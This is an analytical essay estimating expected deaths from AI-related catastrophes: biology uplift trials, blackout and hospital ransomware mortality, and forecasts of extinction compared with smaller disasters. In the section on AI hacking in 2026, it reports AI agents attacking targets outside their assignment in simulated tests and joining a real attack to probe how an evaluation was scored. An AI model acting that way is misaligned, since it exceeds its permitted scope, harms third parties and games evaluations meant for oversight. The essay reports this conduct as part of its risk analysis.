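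Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. That makes Righetti's gain of 10 points unlikely for these models, although his scenario involves graduates with three months, a budget of $100,000 and one continuous project.

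The trial had little power to detect smaller effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. Given the actual rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates weakened the original one, so it carries less weight.

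Even so, a factor of 1.4 is a useful check on Righetti's elevenfold increase for science graduates. If AI multiplied everyone's laboratory success by 1.4 and changed nothing else, his estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 1,600 extra deaths a year, valued at $16 billion. The top of the trial's range would give about 6,000 extra deaths a year, valued at $61 billion, while at the bottom AI would slightly reduce the risk. The trial also didn't measure whether AI makes people more willing to try.

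AI appears to help beginners much more on written tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners working only on computers answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The results differ partly because laboratory work requires practised hands and eyes. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners also struggled to notice when a model was wrong, and those who used AI more did not succeed more often. A model that can answer an expert's precise question may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

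The trial's models date from the summer of 2025 and are already old, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better. The result is good evidence about mid-2025 and a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from written tests alone, but it cannot show that Righetti's threshold is still far away.

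Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. This is a reason to give expert forecasts of AI uplift less weight than the experts' credentials suggest, though the evidence comes from a single trial.

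Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their estimates, and nine raised theirs. Individual estimates varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters had put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

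Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a stronger trial result would change their risk estimates. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if success stayed at 5%. At 2.5 million deaths per outbreak, that difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $100 billion. This matches Righetti's headline figure but requires a gain in success of 20 percentage points, twice the gain he assumes. The forecasters did not expect such a large gain soon. Their median prediction for people using AI was 7% success in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

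## AI-enabled failures of power, health care and other infrastructure

Righetti's pandemic model starts with what AI can do and ends with deaths. For infrastructure failures, there is good evidence only about the deaths that follow a failure. Epidemiologists have estimated the deaths from several blackouts and from a series of cyberattacks on hospitals, but nobody seems to have published an estimate that runs from AI's hacking ability to a probability of mass death. The largest of these tolls, about 3,000 in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, is tiny compared with a pandemic's. Predictions of millions of deaths come from scenarios in which the power stays off for a year, and they depend mostly on assumptions about food.

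### How a failure kills

A power cut starts killing people within hours, partly because of how they try to cope with it. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that candles, indoor cooking fires, heaters and generators caused four of the eight deaths officially attributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Other early deaths occur because services stop. When New York City lost power in August 2003, all 11,600 of its traffic signals went out, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* also describes slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs when lifts fail. In buildings with more than six floors, the pumps that supply drinking water stopped too, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among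 Vulnerable New York City Residents*. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that someone uses electric medical equipment in 7.6% of the city's households.

After a day or two without power, the weather matters more. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Texas officially attributes 246 deaths to the winter storm and grid collapse of February 2021. Hypothermia killed 161 of these people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for instance when they could not get dialysis or oxygen, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

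When a power outage lasts weeks or months, the health system deteriorates. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and crews needed more than 200 days to restore power to most residents. According to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again after a month, and dialysis centres seem to have run short of generator fuel and clean water.

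### The toll of four blackouts

Official counts miss many of these deaths because a death certificate that lists a heart attack rarely notes that the lift was out of order. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect without the event.

In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) fitted a model to daily deaths in New York from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends. During the two days of the 2003 blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, a total of about 90 excess deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout did not only kill people who would have died a few days later anyway.

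The Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours, in mild weather, and killed fewer people relative to the population. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, and no clear excess in Portugal. An earlier Spanish estimate, by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, was 147, but its interval included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain falls to 72 and is not distinguishable from zero. They suggest that the blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days. If so, a fixed VSL greatly overstates the loss, since a week of life is worth only about $8,300 at the $433,000 per life-year used earlier. But their figures fit this explanation poorly, and chance variation is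 at least as likely to have caused the fall. Among people over 84, the frailest group, the estimated excess grew from 99 over three days to 127 over the week, while the estimate for younger people fell.

The method of counting makes a larger difference in Texas. The state counted 246 deaths using death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports that it verified, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) compared deaths in the week ending 20 February with a forecast based on earlier years, subtracted Covid-19 deaths, and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The forecast allows for the season but not for that week's temperature, so the 702 includes people the cold would have killed even with the power on. The same method showed no clear rise in deaths from Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 Texans, so it can miss a disaster of that size.

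Puerto Rico's first official death toll from Hurricane María was 64. George Washington University researchers commissioned by the governor estimated 2,975 deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290 in the summary reprinted by Latino Rebels. Other estimates range from 1,205, cited in *Many old people taking care of old people*, to 4,645, from a Harvard survey described in *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. All of these estimates include deaths from wind and flooding as well as from the loss of power.

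Longer outages killed a larger share of the population: about 4 people per million in Spain, 11 in New York, 24 in Texas and 890 in Puerto Rico. The Puerto Rican rate is about 80 times New York's, but many Puerto Ricans were without power for more than 100 times as long. These cases therefore provide no evidence that daily deaths rise over the first months of an outage. The places also differ in weather and wealth, and Puerto Rico had help that an entire country might lack. The mainland sent supplies, and people could leave, which largely explains why the island's population fell by about 280,000 in five months.

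### Ransomware in hospitals

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence on cyberattacks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

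An earlier draft by the same researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The date of an attack is close to random for patients because criminals choose it for their own reasons. The death rate in attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points compared with patients elsewhere in the same state, though this result is only marginally significant, and by 1.2 points compared with patients in hospitals attacked later. For the 31 most disruptive attacks, the rise was between 1.3 and 1.9 points.

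Two other findings make these deaths harder to price. The draft found no similar rise in mortality within 30 days of discharge, so some victims may have been close to death already. It also found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the diverted emergency patients without a rise in their own death rates. An attack that disabled every hospital in a region at once would remove that protection, and the draft cannot show how many people would then die.

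SecureWorld (2024) reports that the researchers estimate the total at 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The true number is probably higher because other patients were also at risk.

### Deaths compared with economic losses

Pricing each death at $10 million gives the following results.

| Event | Deaths | Value of deaths | Economic loss | Deaths as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
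| New York blackout, 2003 | 90 | $0.9 billion | about $1 billion | nearly half |
| Texas storm and blackout, 2021 | 702 | $7 billion | $195 billion | 3% |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico | 2,975 | $30 billion | $90–100 billion | about a quarter |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42–67 | $0.4–0.7 billion | about $0.25 billion | 63–73% |

The economic loss figures measure different things. New York's is the city comptroller's estimate, made at the time, of lost output and spoiled goods. Those for Texas and Puerto Rico consist largely of storm damage, which a cyberattack on the grid would not cause. The hospital figure is the draft's estimate of $1.5 million in lost revenue per hospital, multiplied by 163. It leaves out the cost of investigations and lawsuits but includes revenue that moved to neighbouring hospitals.

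The Texas figure is the least certain, since it comes from a photo caption in the San Antonio Current, but the loss would have to be 28 times smaller for deaths to make up half of the total. An analyst who priced only the deaths in Texas would miss nearly all of the cost. In hospitals, deaths make up most of the cost, so an insurer that counted only lost revenue would miss most of it. A purely digital blackout would probably resemble New York's more than Texas's, with deaths and lost output costing similar amounts.

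### A year without power

Most larger scenarios include little about deaths. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves 93 million Americans without power, and estimates the economic loss at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. It predicts a rise in mortality but does not price it. At New York's death rate, such an outage would kill about 1,000 people, a loss valued at $10 billion. At Puerto Rico's rate, it would kill 83,000, a loss valued at $830 billion, but only if it lasted for months, and Lloyd's expected power to return to most areas much sooner.

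The best-known claim about a longer outage is that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans. It comes from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman described a novel in which nine-tenths of the population dies after a nuclear explosion high above the country disables its electronics. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on such attacks, replied that the figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that the United States could support perhaps 30 million people as a mainly rural economy.

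Critics dispute the premise that the whole country would lose power. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by utilities, concluded that a single explosion of this kind could black out a region but not the nation. Members of Graham's commission have disputed the institute's assumptions about the strength of the pulse. Neither side was discussing cyberattacks, which may leave equipment intact and so require shorter repairs, though the Stuxnet worm did destroy Iranian centrifuges.

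The food argument is also weak. The country's past population of 30 million does not show that it could feed only 30 million without industry. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. A person needs about 200 kg a year, so each hectare could feed six people, and the United States has around 160 million hectares of cropland. The difficulty is getting through the first year, because stored food would last only a few months, farmers would lack fuel, fertiliser and draught animals, and most people live far from the fields. Denkenberger and colleagues also expect mass starvation if nobody prepares, but they describe this as an assumption made in earlier work.

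Applying Puerto Rico's death rate to 330 million Americans gives about 295,000 deaths. The claim that 90% would die gives 297 million, about a thousand times as many. The lower figure is too low for a year-long national blackout, because there would be no unaffected mainland to send help. The higher one requires that almost nobody adapts and no other country helps. Even if the annual chance of such a blackout were known to be 1 in 10,000, the estimated value of preventing it would range from about $300 million a year using the lower figure to $300 billion using the higher one.

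### Preparing for a world without industry

Denkenberger and colleagues compare two uses of money: research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, and preparation for a collapse of industry. The collapse might follow a solar storm, a nuclear explosion at high altitude, a severe pandemic or a coordinated cyberattack. Their preparations are cheap, at $30 million to $50 million for backup radio, tested instructions for farming and making tools by hand, and government plans. Unlike the other calculations here, theirs counts future generations. It measures the share of humanity's long-term potential that each dollar saves:

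benefit per dollar = annual chance of collapse × potential lost in a collapse × share of that loss averted × years of protection / cost

They ran two versions. Model 1 uses mostly Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, while Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the average inputs for a worldwide collapse, with their product in the last row.

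| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of collapse | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost in a collapse | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
| Years of protection | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Potential saved per $1 million | 0.016% | 0.00008% |

The two results differ by a factor of about 200, and much of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about how well $30 million to $50 million of planning would work.

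The paper's main result is that the first dollars spent on preparation are more cost-effective than further spending on AGI safety, with at least 99% confidence in both models. For the whole programme, preparation is on average 100 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in Model 1 but only a fifth as cost-effective in Model 2. Preparation still has a 76% chance of being the better choice in Model 2, because AGI safety's high average comes from a small chance of an enormous payoff. Cost-benefit analysis compares averages, so under Model 2 it favours AGI safety over the full programme. The paper makes a good case for the cheapest preparations, such as giving governments written instructions, but a weaker one for spending the full $50 million.

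The authors have an interest in the answer, since Denkenberger and others work with an organisation that promotes such preparations. They say they know of no quantitative estimate of the probability of a coordinated cyberattack on this scale, so the paper cannot supply one for AI.

They cite unpublished results in which AGI safety research saves the life of someone alive today for between $16 and $12,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefits would be more than 800 times the cost even at $12,000 per life. They think preparing for a loss of industry would probably be competitive but leave the calculation to future work.

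### AI hacking in 2026 and the missing probability

AI's ability to attack computer systems grew quickly in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, about seven months after it first treated a model as High, the level below. Only a small group of testers can use the full capability, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

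The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Outside simulation, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how an evaluation was scored. An AI system might therefore damage infrastructure without any human intending it.

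None of these results is a probability of mass death. A success rate in a simulation does not say how often anyone would attack a real power grid, whether its operators would stop them, or how long repairs would take. A model like Righetti's would need at least four numbers:

deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes an outage × people affected × deaths per person affected

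Tests of AI capability mainly help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. To be useful here, they would have to include defenders, who also have AI, and the control systems that real utilities use. How often attacks are attempted depends on intent. States may already be able to cause outages but hold back for fear of retaliation, and better tools would not necessarily change that. An estimate of attempts would also have to include those by AI systems that act without instructions. The blackout studies give the death rate only for outages like those they measured. If 10 million people lose power, about 110 die at New York's rate and 8,900 at Puerto Rico's, so the time needed for repairs can matter more than AI's effect on the chance of success. To kill a tenth of the people affected, an outage would have to be more than 100 times as deadly as Puerto Rico's.

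Hospital attacks have the best data, and ordinary cybercrime against hospitals kills far fewer people than a catastrophe would. Ransomware killed roughly 7 to 11 Medicare patients a year between 2016 and 2021. At the same number of deaths per attack, criminals would have to hit every American hospital at least seven times a year to cause the 12,000 annual deaths in Righetti's pandemic scenario. But deaths per attack would rise if AI let attackers disable many hospitals at once and patients had nowhere else to go. A model would therefore need data on how mortality changes when neighbouring hospitals fail together, and on how often a single attack could cause that.

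## Sub-extinction events and extinction compared by expected deaths among people alive today

Extinction would kill everyone, but smaller catastrophes are more likely, so either could account for more of the expected deaths from AI. Write P(c) for the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, extinction included, and P(e) for the probability of extinction. Sub-extinction events account for more deaths if

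(P(c) − P(e)) × average share killed > P(e)

where the average covers only catastrophes that leave survivors. The two sides are equal when the average share is P(e) / (P(c) − P(e)), the break-even share. The VSL does not appear because it would multiply both sides. Survivors' losses would help sub-extinction events slightly, but they add little to the cost per death when a tenth or more of humanity dies.

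For AI, the most detailed forecasts put the break-even share by 2100 at 22% or 33%, depending on the forecasters, and the true average share of people killed in sub-extinction events could be above or below that. For engineered pandemics, sub-extinction events account for more expected deaths than extinction on most estimates.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the step from a war that kills 99% of humanity to one that kills everyone mattered more than the step from peace to 99%, because extinction prevents all later generations from existing. If only the present generation counts, the step from peace to 99% matters more, as Alexandrie and Eden explain in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. The paper also examines whether smaller catastrophes might reduce the population for a very long time, but that debate is about people not yet born.

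### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for both probabilities. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

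With the thresholds given earlier (10% of humanity dead within five years, or fewer than 5,000 survivors), the median forecasts for AI imply these break-even shares.

| Forecasters | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
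| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 28% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 33% |

Every catastrophe in these forecasts kills more than 10% of humanity, so if the break-even share is below 10%, sub-extinction events cause more expected deaths than extinction, whatever their sizes. The share is below 10% in both groups' forecasts for 2030 and in the superforecasters' forecast for 2050. For 2100, whether sub-extinction events or extinction causes more expected deaths depends on how large the average sub-extinction catastrophe is.

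### How large the average catastrophe would be

AI has never caused a catastrophe of this size, so the average share killed must be assumed. One option is to spread the sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that an event is as likely to kill between 10% and 20% of humanity as between 20% and 40%. This gives an average of 0.9 / ln 10, or 39%. Another option is the Pareto distribution used earlier for epidemics, cut off at 100%. With an exponent of 1, the average is (ln 10) / 9, or 26%. Higher exponents make large events rarer and lower the average further.

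| Spread of sizes between 10% and 100% | Average share killed | Sub-extinction deaths per extinction death, superforecasters | Sub-extinction deaths per extinction death, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even on a log scale | 39% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 32% | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Exponent 1 | 26% | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Exponent 1.6 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.61 |

If sizes are spread evenly on a log scale, sub-extinction events account for more expected deaths than extinction in both groups' forecasts. With an exponent of 1, this is still true for the superforecasters, but extinction accounts for more in the experts' forecasts. All the ratios are between one half and 2, which is a small difference for forecasts about the year 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction amounts to 32 million expected deaths, compared with 37 million to 57 million from sub-extinction events for exponents up to 1.

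The tournament's teams recorded arguments that are relevant to the size of an AI catastrophe as well as its probability. Some participants thought that AI would struggle to cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI might use up the resources people need to live, or make the Earth uninhabitable.

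The chance that people in remote places would survive is a reason to lower the probability of extinction, but that probability then shifts to events that kill nearly everyone. Suppose half of the experts' sub-extinction catastrophes kill 95% of humanity and the rest kill 15%. The average death toll is then 55% of humanity, and expected deaths from sub-extinction events exceed those from extinction by 65%. An event that leaves 10,000 people alive counts as sub-extinction, although for people alive today it is practically as bad as extinction and might have the same cause. Higher expected deaths from sub-extinction events are therefore not automatically a reason to move money from controlling AI to pandemics or power grids.

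### Why the medians are only a guide

Subtracting one group median from another gives only a rough answer here, as it did for Righetti's reviewers. An example with three invented forecasters shows how misleading the result can be.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 900% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Group medians | 2% | 0.4% | 25% |
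| Group means | 4.3% | 0.5% | 12% |

For A, extinction accounts for more expected deaths than sub-extinction events do, and for B and C it accounts for fewer, whatever the sizes of the catastrophes. The medians wrongly suggest that the comparison depends on the average size in all three cases. Expected deaths should be calculated from means, as noted earlier, but a few very high forecasts can dominate a mean. The best method would be to run the test separately on each participant's answers.

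Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group that was best at predicting other people's answers. The medians were 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction among the 16 superforecasters, and 3% and 0.24% among the five experts. The break-even shares are 5% and 9%, so sub-extinction events account for more expected deaths in both groups. This is weak evidence, since there were only five experts and nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' answers carries over to predicting the next 75 years. Superforecasters also know each other's views unusually well.

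The experts were not a representative sample. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. About half of the experts dropped out.

The wording of the questions may matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in a million" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities. If asking for percentages still inflated the participants' estimates, it probably did so more for extinction than for catastrophe, because people rarely use percentages for very small probabilities. Correcting for this would then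 raise the share of expected deaths that comes from sub-extinction events.

### Engineered pathogens

The organisers kept the worst biological scenarios out of the main tournament because they feared that discussing them in detail might spread dangerous ideas. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the separate surveys that covered these scenarios. In the final survey, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. The break-even share, at which expected deaths from sub-extinction pandemics equal those from extinction, is 1.3% of humanity. Even if every sub-extinction pandemic killed only 10% of humanity, expected deaths from these pandemics would be eight times those from extinction. If they killed 39% on average, expected deaths would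 be about 31 times those from extinction.

The median biorisk expert gave 3% and 1%, so sub-extinction events cause more expected deaths than extinction only if they kill more than half of humanity on average. None of the distributions in the table above has an average that high. But only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so a change in one answer could change the median a lot, while the superforecasters' result is based on 73 people.

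The two groups disagree by a factor of about 4 on catastrophe and 100 on extinction, so they disagree mainly about whether a pathogen could kill practically everyone. The expert figures are consistent with a one in three chance that a pathogen bad enough to kill a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose.

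### What heavy tails imply

In the calculations so far, forecasters set the probability of extinction separately, so a higher exponent raises extinction's share of expected deaths by making the other events smaller. If one Pareto curve instead describes events of every size, a higher exponent lowers that share because it also makes extinction rarer.

Under such a curve, events ten times as large are 10^α times rarer, where α is the exponent. Each tenfold range of death tolls therefore contributes 10^(1−α) times as many expected deaths as the range below it:

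| Exponent α | Expected deaths from each tenfold range, relative to the range below | Source of the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 3.9 times | wars, 1820–1997 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | chemical and biological terrorism |
| 1 | the same | dividing line |
| 1.6 | one quarter | another estimate for war deaths |

The largest events account for most expected deaths when the exponent is below 1, and smaller events do when it is above 1. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses exponents of 0.41 and 0.5, while Grilo's *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* uses 1.6. The estimates for war fall on both sides of 1, although wars are far better documented than anything AI might do.

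The tournament's forecasts also imply values for the exponent α. Extinction kills ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so α is log10(P(c) / P(e)), or 0.75 for the superforecasters on AI and 0.60 for the experts. The average sub-extinction catastrophe then kills 28% of humanity for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts. Expected sub-extinction deaths are therefore 1.3 times expected extinction deaths for the superforecasters and 0.9 times for the experts. These are reasonable middle estimates because they depend only on the forecasts and the shape of the curve.

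Extending the same curve below 10% changes the result. If α is less than 1, all sub-extinction events together account for α / (1 − α) times as many expected deaths as extinction, so they account for more whenever α is above one half. The ratio is 3 for the superforecasters and 1.5 for the experts. But the experts' curve also implies about two AI disasters by 2100 that each kill more than 8 million people, which is a reason not to trust it at that scale.

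### A case for preparing for smaller disasters

Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses heavy-tailed distributions to argue that saving lives in normal times does more expected good than saving them in catastrophes. He measures a year's severity by r, the population at the start of the year divided by the population at the end. He assumes that the value of saving a life is proportional to r, because each survivor matters more for humanity's future when fewer people survive. The probability density of a year with severity r is proportional to r^−(α+1). Multiplying this density by the value of saving a life gives a quantity proportional to r^−α, which falls as severity rises.

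From the tournament's forecasts for all risks together, Grilo derives an α of 0.153 for superforecasters and 0.0835 for experts. These exponents are much lower than those above because they apply to r rather than the number of deaths. At a severity that leaves one person in a thousand alive, the expected value is still 35% of its normal level using the superforecasters' α and 56% using the experts'. Grilo thinks the tournament overestimated extinction risk, and with his own extinction estimate of 0.1%, the figure drops to about 12%.

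Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about defences against extinction, replied that the largest events are often bigger than a power law predicts. These events, called "dragon kings", tend to occur when something causes very large events but not small ones, and he thought that new technology might do this. A misaligned superintelligence would be an example, since nobody could use chatbot accidents to estimate how often one might kill everybody. Grilo answered that some distributions deviate in the other direction. In his data on annual war deaths, the tail is flatter than a power law for tolls between 0.01% and 0.1% of the world population, but falls much faster beyond that.

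With an exponent of 1.6, Grilo had calculated that spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly should be only 1/63,000 as large. Another reader objected that this compared exact death tolls, whereas prevention programmes target ranges of sizes, which are wider for large wars. After correcting the arithmetic, both agreed that wars with 10 to 100 deaths would account for 251 times as many expected deaths as wars with 100,000 to 1 million, if the exponent is right. The reader thought 251 a far better multiplier than 63,000. Before the correction, however, the reader had argued that even a multiplier of 63 was too high, because military deaths in the twentieth century suggested that preventing great-power wars should have come first. Grilo accepted that real decisions need a cost-effectiveness analysis of specific measures.

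His argument refutes the common shortcut of calling a disaster 10,000 times as important because it would kill 10,000 times as many people, but it doesn't show that smaller AI disasters matter more than extinction. Showing that would require an exponent for AI, and Cotton-Barratt's objection is a good reason to doubt that a single exponent applies.

### The range missing from a biosecurity estimate

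Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared the cost of preventing biological attacks of different sizes. They assumed that $250 billion would bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century, preventing 20% of the deaths from ordinary attacks and 1% of the extinction risk. Their formula is

cost per life-year = cost / (number of events × life-years lost per event × share of risk removed)

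For attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, the estimated cost is between $250,000 and $2.5 million per life-year. For extinction, the cost depends on whether the risk estimate comes from a 2008 survey of conference participants, a model of research on dangerous viruses, or an extrapolation from past terrorism and war. When all future generations are counted, the three methods give costs between 12 cents and $1,600 per life-year. With a 5% discount rate, which removes most of the weight of future generations, the survey gives between $1,300 and $52,000, the virus model between $330,000 and $16 million, and the extrapolation between $190,000 and $500,000.

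They conclude that reducing extinction risk remains a better investment than preventing small attacks, even for policymakers with short horizons. But their cost table omits death tolls between 100,000 and extinction, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed. Their extrapolation can fill the gap. It assumes that one attack occurs each year, that the exponent is 0.5, and that a tenth of attacks with more than 5 billion deaths lead to extinction. With today's population, this gives the following expected deaths:

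| Size of attack | Expected deaths per century | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 deaths | 32,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 to 5 billion deaths | 7.0 million | 48% |
| More than 5 billion deaths, with survivors | at least 6.4 million | 44% |
| Extinction | 1.2 million | 8% |

The cost table leaves out the range that contains more than nine-tenths of the expected deaths. If better health systems prevented 20% of those deaths, the cost would be about $1,900 per life-year without discounting. If they prevented only 1%, the cost would be about $37,000 per life-year, compared with about $430,000 for extinction.

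The virus model leads to the same conclusion. It assumes that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from such research would end in extinction, and the estimate cited for an outbreak of an ordinary laboratory influenza is 4 million to 80 million deaths. Ten thousand such pandemics would kill between 5 and 96 times as many people as a single extinction would today. Only the conference survey leaves the question open. Its 10% chance of a pandemic with a billion deaths and 2% chance of extinction give a break-even share of 25%.

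All of these are extrapolations from very limited data, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie emphasize about their own models. Still, if we count only people alive today, their result supports preventing large attacks in general more strongly than it supports focusing on extinction.

### What extinction prevention is worth to the living

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asked whether reducing extinction risk is still worthwhile on person-affecting views, which give no weight to people who might never exist. He multiplied a population of 7.6 billion by an average of 32.5 remaining years of life to get 247 billion life-years at stake. He assumed that the risk of extinction this century is 1%, spread evenly over the years, and, following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by about a hundredth.

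Lewis's model gives a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He considers this worse than the best global health charities but better than much medical spending in rich countries. The mean may be too pessimistic. He expects $1 billion to save about 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. The mean is probably higher because it averages the cost per life-year over random draws, and a few very expensive draws raise it. At $3,000 per life-year, each expected death prevented costs about $100,000, or 1% of a $10 million VSL.

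A commenter on the forum version of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* pointed out that most measures against extinction would also prevent smaller catastrophes, and guessed that this might multiply the benefit by ten. If a measure cuts both risks by the same percentage and the average sub-extinction catastrophe kills 39% of humanity, the tournament's forecasts imply that including the smaller events multiplies the benefit for AI by 2.8 on the superforecasters' figures and 2.2 on the experts'. For engineered pathogens, the multiplier is 32 on the superforecasters' figures but only 1.8 on the biorisk experts'. The commenter's guess is therefore too high for AI and could be far too low for pathogens.

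Other estimates are much more favourable. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of saving a current life at $375 by reducing existential risk from AI and $1,000 by reducing it from pathogens, compared with $4,500 for charities such as those that distribute bed nets. The gap between $375 and Lewis's $100,000 comes mostly from different guesses about how likely extinction is and how much spending can reduce the risk.

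### Events that kill less than a tenth of humanity

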